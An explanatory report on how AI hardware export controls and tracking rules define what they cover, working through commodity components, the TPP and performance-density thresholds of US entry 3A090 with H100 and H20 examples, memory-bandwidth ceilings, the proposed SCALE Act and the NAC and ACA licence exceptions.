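# Commodity components and exemptions in AI hardware tracking rules

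## What AI hardware rules track and what they leave out

Governments have begun to control and count the machines that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Export controls restrict which foreign buyers can get the most powerful chips. Reporting laws, most of which are not yet in force, would require owners to disclose large installations, and researchers have drafted treaties under which inspectors would track chips from the factory to the data centre. Each of these rules has to define what it covers, because a large AI data centre contains millions of parts and an ordinary data centre uses many of the same ones. The rules often leave out consumer graphics cards, memory, circuit boards, network switches, cables, screws and small shipments.

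### One server and the hall around it

The DGX H100 is a server from NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI chips. It is about 36 cm high and weighs about 130 kg. The table follows NVIDIA's published parts list for the server and takes the number of switch chips from NVIDIA's *Core Components*.

| Part | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (H100 chips) | 8 | Do the arithmetic of training and running AI models |
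| Central processors | 2 | Run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators |
| Switch chips | 4 | Pass data between the eight accelerators |
| Memory modules | 32 | Hold working data for the central processors |
| Network cards | 10 | Connect the server to other servers, storage and administrators |
| Drives | 10 | Store the operating system and a local copy of data |
| Power supplies | 6 | Convert the incoming current; two are spares |

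That makes 72 items. Eight are accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed for drawing images. It suits AI because AI and image drawing both consist of very many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Central processors are better at varied, step-by-step work. Circuit boards hold the chips and carry signals between them. There are also fans, heat sinks and the screws that close the cover, which NVIDIA's safety notes mention but no count includes.

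A single server is too small for the largest models, so buyers connect many. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard hall in which 32 servers, with 256 accelerators in total, form one unit. The tested design goes up to four units. Separate networks link the servers to one another, to storage and to the administrators. Each network needs switches to direct traffic between ports. Copper cables can carry signals over short distances. Longer links use fibre cables, with optical modules that convert electrical signals into light and back. The DGX H100 comes with six power cords but no network cables or adaptors, so the buyer gets those separately, perhaps from another seller. One server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so the hall also needs enough power and cooling equipment for all its servers.

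Newer machines pack the same components more tightly. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack with 72 accelerators, more than 5,000 copper cables and, by NVIDIA's count, over 600,000 parts. NVIDIA also gives a count of 1.2 million for an NVL72 system; the total depends on what is counted as a single part. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* puts the rack's power draw at 120 kilowatts and describes liquid-cooling nozzles and a bus bar, a metal rail that distributes current, at the back.

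### Why rules fix on the accelerator

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating computing power instead of data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect training because it needs power-hungry physical facilities, states can deny people access to advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. This case applies much better to the accelerator than to the rest of the machine.

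Very few firms can make AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. An inspectorate could therefore count accelerators at a handful of sites. Accelerators are also expensive enough that the cost of some paperwork would be small relative to their price. Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack costs $3 million, according to Xataka On's *Nvidia’s AI Supercomputer Costs $3 Million*, or about $42,000 per accelerator including the rest of the rack's hardware. Accelerators also have no good substitute, whereas buyers can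 replace one brand of memory module with another.

Concentrated production makes AI chips easier to count as they leave the factory, but it helps less with tracking them afterwards. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and chips with smaller or unknown owners. Tracking common parts such as fans is unlikely to work if chips, the scarcest part in the building, are this hard to follow.

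### Commodity components and bulk items

A commodity component is a mass-produced part with many sellers and many uses, and nobody normally tracks individual units after sale. Typical examples are memory modules, drives and power supplies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of American chipmakers, also lists smaller chips in AI servers that fit this description, including power chips, converters between analogue and digital signals, and input-output controllers, all made with older production processes. Many of these parts carry serial numbers, but nobody keeps a record of where each one went.

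A bulk item is one that the seller handles by count, weight or value per lot, without identifying single units. Examples include screws and cable on a reel. Bulk items and commodity components are overlapping but distinct categories. A memory module, for example, is a commodity component that might ship singly with its serial number on the invoice or by the thousand on a pallet.

Commodity status is also a matter of degree. HBM is memory, but it is not a commodity because only three companies make it. A fast network card may have only one maker and still be used in many machines unrelated to AI.

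The main argument against tracking every part is the number of entries it would require. NVIDIA says its partners produce about 1,000 of the newer GB300 racks a week. If each has as many parts as its predecessor, a register of accelerators would gain 72,000 entries a week, while a register of all parts would gain 600 million. Those parts would be worth five dollars each on average, and most would be worth far less because the accelerators account for much of the price. Routine repairs would also soon make many entries wrong. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has procedures for replacing fans, power supplies, memory modules, drives and network cards. Even a correct entry would reveal little, because the location of a power supply is very weak evidence about whether anyone there is training a model.

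Commodity parts such as cooling equipment are better evidence of a data centre when they are present in large quantities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. But this method monitors buildings and doesn't require a register of parts.

### Counting computing power

A rule that tracks accelerators needs a unit of computing performance, because chips differ too much to simply count them. The basic measure is operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. This figure means little without the bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100, for example, does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

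Advertised speeds also need correcting for sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA still counts the skipped operations when it lists the DGX H100 at 32 petaFLOPS, or 32 quadrillion operations per second, at 8 bits. Without sparsity, the server reaches about 16 petaFLOPS, or two per accelerator.

In 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule that covers large clusters (machines connected so that they can work on one computation). Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity" but doesn't specify a bit length. The number of H100s needed to reach that threshold depends on the bit length, and is about 50,000 at 8 bits and about 100,000 at 16 bits. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, avoids this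 ambiguity by weighting speed by bit length, and an H100's TPP is roughly 16,000.

Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the technology outlet TechCrunch translated a limit of 12 million TPP into about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and the division does give 750. The unit is convenient but ignores differences in memory. An H200 counts as one H100 here, although eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory and eight H100s have only 640, a difference that can matter a good deal for running large models. Conversions from electricity are rougher still. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at the DGX H100's maximum draw, 10 megawatts would power about 980 servers, or 7,800 accelerators,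 before counting the electricity needed for cooling.

### Three kinds of rule

Export licensing has the most existing law. BIS, part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies its entry on the US control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, with the 3 standing for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Entry 4A090, in the computer category, covers machines that contain such chips, and related entries ending in ".z" cover products from elsewhere on the list that contain one. Whether the exporter then needs a licence depends on the destination, the customer and the use.

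These controls are in force. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licences to export to about 40 countries, and to export anywhere to companies with headquarters in China and certain other states. On 19 November 2026, an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the agency still takes comments, added five countries and a control on data centres that supply large amounts of computing to such companies. It also removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme with national quotas that the government never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed two licence exceptions as well.

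The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states in a footnote that, under an executive order, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" now replaces "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for the chips and servers covered by the familiar ECCNs. The term can mislead because it does not refer to superintelligence in the philosophers' sense, a system far beyond human ability.

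The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

Domestic registration and reporting laws track the hardware inside a country, regardless of who sold it. The United States came close to having such a law. A 2023 executive order required reporting for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and the 2024 BIS proposal raised the networking threshold to 300. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the proposal's basis. Ansari takes the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively workable,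 but concedes that nobody tested its accuracy against people with a reason to hide something. That interpretation seems generous, given how briefly the scheme lasted.

Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a Malaysian plan to collect data on operators, locations and numbers of GPUs. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, so this too is still a proposal, although Malaysia already has its own export controls on AI chips.

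International agreements exist only as drafts by researchers and advocates. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only one would place export controls on chips other than AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and central processors from their comparison and leave open whether such chips could also be used to break an agreement, which is a large gap for a treaty meant to stop every dangerous training run.

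### Exclusions and exemptions

Rules leave items out in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is an exclusion, a limit in the rule's definition that means the rule never covered the item. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports an example from Malaysia's trade minister, who said data centres would have to disclose only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. The ministry would receive no filings about other GPUs. The set of GPUs covered would also change whenever the US amended its control list, without any decision by Malaysia.

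An exemption releases someone from a duty for an item that the definition covers, often on conditions. Under the November 2026 rule, companies with headquarters in the United States can receive chips in the five added countries without a licence, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule still covers the chips, and the authority still gets some information about them.

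The wording of a rule does not always show whether it contains an exclusion or an exemption. BIS writes that its new data-centre licence requirement "will not apply" to commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts. This works as an exemption, though it is worded like an exclusion, because the chips are still controlled and release from the requirement depends on what someone does with them. Somebody therefore has to establish the use.

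### Which items, how many, and what goes on record

Drafters of an AI hardware tracking rule have to decide which items it covers, the quantity at which its duties begin, and what the seller or owner must record about each item. These decisions depend on one another. A DGX H100 is one item under a rule that counts servers, eight under a rule that counts accelerators, and 72 under a rule that counts everything on the parts list. A ten-item threshold would apply to a single DGX H100 only in the last case.

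A rule can miss hardware that matters for its purpose, for instance when a buyer can assemble the same computing power from chips that each fall below the limit. It can also burden hardware that does not matter for that purpose. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the AI Diffusion Rule did this by covering mainstream products for gaming, education and agriculture. The association represents the companies that would have borne the cost, so its account of the burden deserves some skepticism.

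The association's most specific objection is harder to dismiss. A companion rule on chip factories presumed that wafers (the discs on which chips are made) and dies (the single chips cut from them) were for data centres if they held logic circuits from a sufficiently advanced process. This presumption makes it harder for a front company to pass off an AI chip as something else. But the association argued that the computing power of one die would then count against a country's quota each time the die moved between production stages, until the total bore no relation to the computers actually in the country. The government never enforced the quotas, so the size of the error was never measured.

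## Performance thresholds for chips

Entry 3A090 of the US control list separates AI chips from other chips by speed. It uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which a chipmaker can calculate from figures it already has. At least two well-known chips are within two percent of a limit, so a small difference in counting can change how BIS treats an export.

### The two formulas

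The notes to the entry, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), define TPP as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, and neural networks consist mostly of this computation repeated many times. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as working at 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up. If it can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest that any of them gives.

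The 2 in the TPP formula is easy to misapply because datasheets already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The advertised speed therefore equals 2 × MacTOPS, and TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length. BIS gives the example of a chip with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Doubling again would incorrectly give 9,600. BIS added this explanation to its notes after companies said that there were several ways to calculate the previous measure. The agency agreed that its earlier notes had been inadequate for a consistent reading (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

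The notes base TPP on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, which makes it easy to apply and fairly hard to dispute. TPP doesn't measure how much of that speed a real program gets, which also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips.

The second measure relates that speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon and are typical of advanced processes. It excludes memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors. A chip made entirely with flat transistors therefore has an applicable die area of zero and no defined density, so only a limit based on TPP alone clearly applies to it. This gap is probably minor, since older processes make slower and more power-hungry chips, but a drafter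 could close it with one sentence.

### The limits in paragraphs .a and .b

Each of the two paragraphs has two alternative tests. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets both conditions in any of that paragraph's rows in the table.

| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
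| .b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A note removes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that nobody designs or markets for data centres.

In 2023 BIS described the data-centre chips in paragraph .a as the most powerful, and those in paragraph .b as weaker chips that an actor with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. Exporting a data-centre chip under paragraph .a to China required a licence. For a data-centre chip under paragraph .b, the exporter could instead notify BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies and could refuse it. Exporters could not use this shorter route for sales to military buyers.

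The density condition in paragraph .b.1 makes a difference only for packages that combine several dies. To have a TPP of 2,400 and a density below 1.6, a chip needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic, but standard lithography equipment can print a single die of only about 860 square millimetres. Any chip with one advanced logic die and a TPP of 2,400 or more therefore meets one of the tests.

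### What density does to small chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a density threshold in October 2023, when it replaced a 2022 test based partly on a chip's data connections. It wanted to stop buyers from getting around the speed limit by using more, smaller data-centre chips that together would be as powerful as a restricted one.

Splitting a chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each but not the density, as the H100 shows. NVIDIA puts the H100's speed at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its die area at 814 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19.4. If a company split the same design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, and the four together would match the original total. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4 and test .a.2 would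 apply.

This protection ends at a TPP of 1,600. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and would meet none of the tests, however dense it was. The rule needs a floor of this kind because the processor in a good phone is also dense, and a density limit alone could cover it. The disadvantage of such small chips is that the buyer needs ten packages instead of one, plus connections for the data that would otherwise move within a single die.

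Density limits make unrestricted computing power more expensive, because a chip has to spread its arithmetic over more silicon to stay below them. At a density of 2.9 instead of 19.4, the same total TPP takes 6.7 times as much advanced die area. The limits don't cap the total computing power anyone can buy, so a buyer with enough money, electricity and floor space can still reach the same total with unrestricted chips.

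### The H100 and the H20

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip meets test .a.1 regardless of its density. Calculating at 16 bits gives the same TPP because the speed halves and the bit length doubles.

The H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, is much closer to the thresholds. Its specified performance is about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. That is too low for .a.1 and 32 short of the minimum for .b.1. The other two tests depend on density. At this TPP, a chip's density is below 3.2 if its applicable die area is more than 740 square millimetres. Analysts generally report that the H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic disabled, which gives a density of about 2.9. The H20 therefore falls outside both paragraphs, though it would fall under paragraph .b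 if it were 1.4 percent faster.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Paragraph .a |
| A quarter of an H100 (hypothetical) | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | Paragraph .a |
| A tenth of an H100 (hypothetical) | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | Neither |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| H20, wrongly calculated with sparsity | 4,736 | 814 | 5.8 | Paragraph .b |

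The last row shows why the notes require dense figures, meaning speeds without sparsity. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed of these chips. Using sparse figures by mistake doesn't change the result for the H100, since 15,832 and 31,664 are both far above 4,800. It does change the result for the H20, and would put the chip just below the limits of paragraph .a on both measures. The mistake also matters when comparing chips from different makers, because only some advertise sparse speeds prominently.

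Whether the H20 represents a failure of the rule depends on what BIS wanted. The limits forced a large reduction in arithmetic performance per chip, and buyers need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the limits had no effect on the H20's memory, which is faster than the H100's. In 2025 BIS required licences for the H20 anyway, without relying on these paragraphs.

### Memory bandwidth as a second ceiling

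Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how fast a chip can run a finished language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 57 tokens.

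This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck again. Training is also mostly limited by arithmetic. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure for a rule about training but a poor one for a rule about running models.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory bandwidth to its criteria for reviewing export license applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left the limits in 3A090 unchanged but changed how BIS reviews applications to export covered chips from the United States to China or Macau. BIS had presumed that it would deny these applications. It now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter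 meets a list of conditions. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and the term includes HBM. The presumption of denial remained for shipments to China from third countries and for Chinese companies' purchases elsewhere.

The agency evidently set the ceilings to fit existing products. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and AMD's published figures put the MI325X at a TPP of about 20,900, or 0.4 percent below the ceiling. Using sparse figures would again give the wrong answer, since they would raise the H200's TPP to 31,664 and take it out of the favourable category.

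The bandwidth ceiling restricts chips with moderate arithmetic performance and very fast memory. If a company disabled half of the arithmetic in a chip with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, the TPP would fall to 18,000, below the 21,000 threshold. With its memory unchanged, the chip could still run the 70-billion-parameter model at up to 114 tokens per second for one user. BIS would treat this chip like an H200 if it considered only TPP, but the chip exceeds the bandwidth ceiling, so the presumption of denial applies.

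BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth to include memory in the same package as the processor and memory outside it, such as the chips on a graphics card. Memory that the processor reaches through a connection to other equipment may count towards interconnect bandwidth instead, but anything left out of that figure must go into the DRAM total, so every memory connection has to be reported in at least one of the two. However, the rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, which is a weakness because an exporter only has to declare the figure and a reviewer has to notice if it is unusually high.

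The rule also no longer relies on advertised specifications. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. This seems sensible when one product misses the threshold by only 0.4 percent.

Neither ceiling limits the number of chips, so BIS also capped volume. The total TPP of a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of its shipments to customers in the United States. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, this amounts to half the number of chips. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the cap as 50 percent of each chip's US sales. BIS expected this policy to result in only about 100 additional licence applications a year.

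### What happened to the older computer limits

US computer controls had the same problem with fixed limits long before AI chips. Mass-market processors kept passing the limits, so the government kept raising them. From the early 1990s until 2006, the controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The 1996 rules set limits of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. By 2002 the limit was 190,000. Even from the higher 1996 limit, this is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months.

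Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, who studied these controls with colleagues in 1995 and 1998, explained that such a limit can work only if it is higher than the performance of machines that governments can't realistically control and lower than the performance that important military uses require. Whether a government can control a machine depends on its speed, size and price, how many exist, whether dealers resell it and how much the buyer needs the maker's engineers. A government can keep track of a room-sized supercomputer under a maintenance contract much more easily than thousands of workstations sold through shops. As ordinary machines became faster, the lowest workable limit rose with them, and once it passed the performance that a military use required, no limit would help control that use.

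The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual computers were ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled ones to get the same performance. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. But in 2001 it criticised the government for raising the limits without adequate justification. These positions are compatible because even if a limit has stopped working, it can be careless to raise it without examining what the faster machines would be used for.

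The finding about uncontrollable mass-market machines applies less to accelerators, at least for now, because a handful of firms make the important chips and sell them at high prices. The finding about linked machines applies more, because large AI models are always trained on linked chips, whereas linking was a workaround for supercomputer buyers in 2000. A performance density threshold addresses this only by making weak chips use more silicon for the same performance to stay under it.

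In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, a traditional supercomputer design, and by 0.3 for others. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the 2008 control list, set the main limit at 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, or trillions of weighted operations per second. A computer without vector processors would reach this limit at 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

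The 2008 list also covered boards specially designed to combine processors, if the combination would exceed 0.75. This only partly solved the problem of linked machines, since it didn't cover ordinary computers that a buyer connected later.

Adjusted peak performance gives strange results for AI chips because it is based on 64-bit operations. These matter for simulating physical systems such as weapons, but AI mostly uses shorter numbers. An H100 does about 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second and would score about 10, or 13 times the 2008 limit of 0.75. The H20's reported 64-bit speed is only about one trillion operations per second. A computer with one H20 would get about 0.3 from that chip, less than half the 2008 limit, even though NVIDIA launched the chip 15 years later. A server with eight would exceed the limit. Both the measure and the limit had become outdated, so raising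 or lowering the limit would not have fixed the problem.

Another entry in *Category 4* is a clearer example. It covered graphics accelerators, from which AI accelerators developed, if they could draw more than 400,000 three-dimensional vectors (short line segments) per second. Even if regulators had updated that figure every year from 2008, it would not have measured a chip's value for AI.

### Three ways to keep a threshold current

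A fixed threshold is the simplest option. The 4,800 limit was the same in February 2025 as in October 2023, and exporters could design products and train staff around it. If the concern is that somebody might train a dangerous model, there is also a principled argument for keeping the threshold fixed, because a given amount of arithmetic doesn't become less useful for training when faster chips appear.

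The drawback is that more and more products exceed the threshold. BIS anticipated this for chips outside data centres and wrote its exclusion partly to keep the limits from covering more and more of them. For data-centre chips, the January 2026 rule relaxed the restriction without changing the threshold. A chip with a TPP of 20,000 still has more than four times the 3A090 threshold, but its exporter may now get a licence that BIS would previously have been expected to refuse. An agency can make this kind of change quickly, but the timing is unpredictable.

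Under scheduled revision, the rule includes future increases in the threshold. The entry does this in its presumption that chips from advanced factories are AI chips for data centres. A factory or an approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, this limit rises for chips without HBM to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027, and to 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later.

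The text gives no figure for 2028. Under a literal reading, a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM could overcome the presumption in this way in December 2027, lose that option in January 2028 and regain it a year later. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion figure to apply through 2028. A drafter can avoid such a gap by writing "from 2027" instead of "in 2027".

Chipmakers benefit from a schedule because they commit to designs years before they sell the chips. But setting one requires guessing the pace of technology in advance. The increase from 30 billion in 2025 to 40 billion in 2029 is about 7 percent a year, and if ordinary chips grow faster than that, more of them will fall under the presumption each year. A schedule also doesn't guarantee stability. In November 2026, before the first increase was due, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the ways chips from designers in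 certain countries can overcome the presumption.

A moving reference ties the limit to something outside the rule, such as the best chip the restricted country can make itself. The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would use that benchmark. Representative John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), showed no further action by June.

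Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would set a ceiling each year on the performance of chips exported to China, Russia and several other countries. The ceiling could be at most 110 percent of the performance of the most capable chip that China both designs and manufactures. A chip would count only if it were in sustained production, in volumes that could meet at least a quarter of the restricted countries' annual demand for AI hardware. If no chip met that condition, the government would deny every application. The ceiling would not ordinarily go down, but the Secretary could lower it in response to a specific national security threat.

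Suppose that the restricted countries want two million AI chips a year, and that Chinese factories make 600,000 of an older model with a TPP of 6,000 and 300,000 of a newer one with a TPP of 12,000. A quarter of demand is 500,000 chips, so only the older model counts and the ceiling is at most 6,600. If production of the newer model passes 500,000 the next year, the ceiling can double to 13,200.

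But the bill doesn't specify whether demand means a number of chips or an amount of computing power. If it means computing power, and the two million chips have an average TPP of 8,000, total demand is 16 billion TPP and a quarter of it is 4 billion. Each Chinese model supplies 3.6 billion, so neither would count, and the result would be a complete ban instead of a ceiling of 6,600. The bill also leaves open whether two versions of a chip with different memory are one item or two, which could determine whether either reaches a quarter of demand.

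Two of its provisions may also conflict. If a Chinese chip qualified one year and none did the next, one provision would require the government to deny all applications, but under the other the ceiling is not supposed to fall without a written determination about a threat. It isn't clear which would prevail.

In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar argues that objective metrics would protect national security and give American companies a level playing field. The idea has some merit. Refusing to sell a chip achieves less when the buyer can get a nearly equal one at home, and an annual procedure would at least make the government explain the threshold it sets. The bill also requires metrics for memory and interconnect bandwidth, and others could be added after two years, so the metrics might keep up with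 changes in chips.

A yearly ceiling based on what China can make raises practical difficulties and, to some extent, difficulties of principle. The government would have to estimate Chinese production and demand, which companies and officials there have reasons to hide or exaggerate, and some of the evidence would be classified. American chipmakers would not know next year's ceiling when they designed a product. The ceiling would also rise with Chinese industry, even if the chips became more dangerous. The bill partly addresses this with a second test, under which the government would presume denial of any sale that would bring the restricted countries' total AI hardware above 5 percent of the amount in the United States. If those countries were already past that level, the yearly ceiling for individual chips would have little effect.

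Even the SCALE Act would keep fixed thresholds. Its definition of AI hardware covers items under 3A090 and the related computer entries, plus anything else the Secretary designates. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, would be outside the moving limit until the Secretary added it by regulation.

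## The exemption for consumer and workstation chips

The limits in entry 3A090 would cover a lot of gaming hardware if they applied to every chip. NVIDIA's RTX 4070, a graphics card that went on sale for $599 in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a die of roughly 294 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 6.3, which would put it in paragraph .a with the H100. BIS keeps such cards out with a further test in the notes to the entry, based on whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for use in data centres.

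### How the answer combines with TPP

| Chip | Not for data centres | Designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Meets only a test in paragraph .b | Outside the entry | Covered, but eligible for a licence exception |
| Meets test .a.2, with a TPP below 4,800 | Outside the entry | Covered, needs a licence |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Covered, but eligible for a licence exception | Covered, needs a licence |

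If a chip is outside entry 3A090, its exporter doesn't need a licence under it and doesn't have to notify BIS. If the chip is covered but eligible for an exception, the exporter can ship it without a licence after meeting some conditions. The exporter has to apply for a licence for any other chip, and BIS presumes denial for exports to China unless the chip is below the January 2026 ceilings.

Chips for any purpose other than a data centre are excluded if their TPP is below 4,800, and qualify for an exemption that requires paperwork if it is 4,800 or higher. An engineer's workstation card therefore gets the same treatment as a gaming card. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, is only partly right in describing this as an exemption for chips in consumer applications.

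### License Exceptions NAC and ACA

BIS created the exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in October 2023. In April 2024 it split off a second one, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for exports that need no notice. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024) sets these terms:

| | NAC | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China; also companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate | Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS lists over national security and missile concerns; also transfers within Macau or an embargoed country |
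| Notice to BIS | At least 25 calendar days before export | None |
| Purchase order | Needed, except for commercial samples | Needed, except for commercial samples |

Other sanctions rules still block both exceptions for countries such as Russia and Iran. Neither exception applies if a separate rule on end uses or end users requires a licence.

A NAC notice includes the chip's TPP, its density, and a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. If BIS doesn't tell the exporter within the 25 days to get a licence, its tracking system posts either a confirmation number or a refusal, so the exporter can't treat silence alone as permission. A lapse in government funding pauses the 25-day period. When BIS split the exceptions, it also decided to review certain licence applications for these items case by case instead of with a presumption of denial, according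 to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value, and those figures can be estimates of future sales. This works for a company that buys 500 workstations but works badly for retailers, because the EAR define the end user as the person who ultimately uses the item, not an intermediary. Read literally, an exporter supplying Chinese retailers would need a notice for each of the retailers' customers. BIS may well accept a distributor's name in practice, but a drafter should provide for retail sales explicitly.

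The government could count exports made under the exemption, because Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification required) and C68 (NAC)* assigned separate codes in customs filings to those with and without notice, but exporters of cards outside the entry use neither code.

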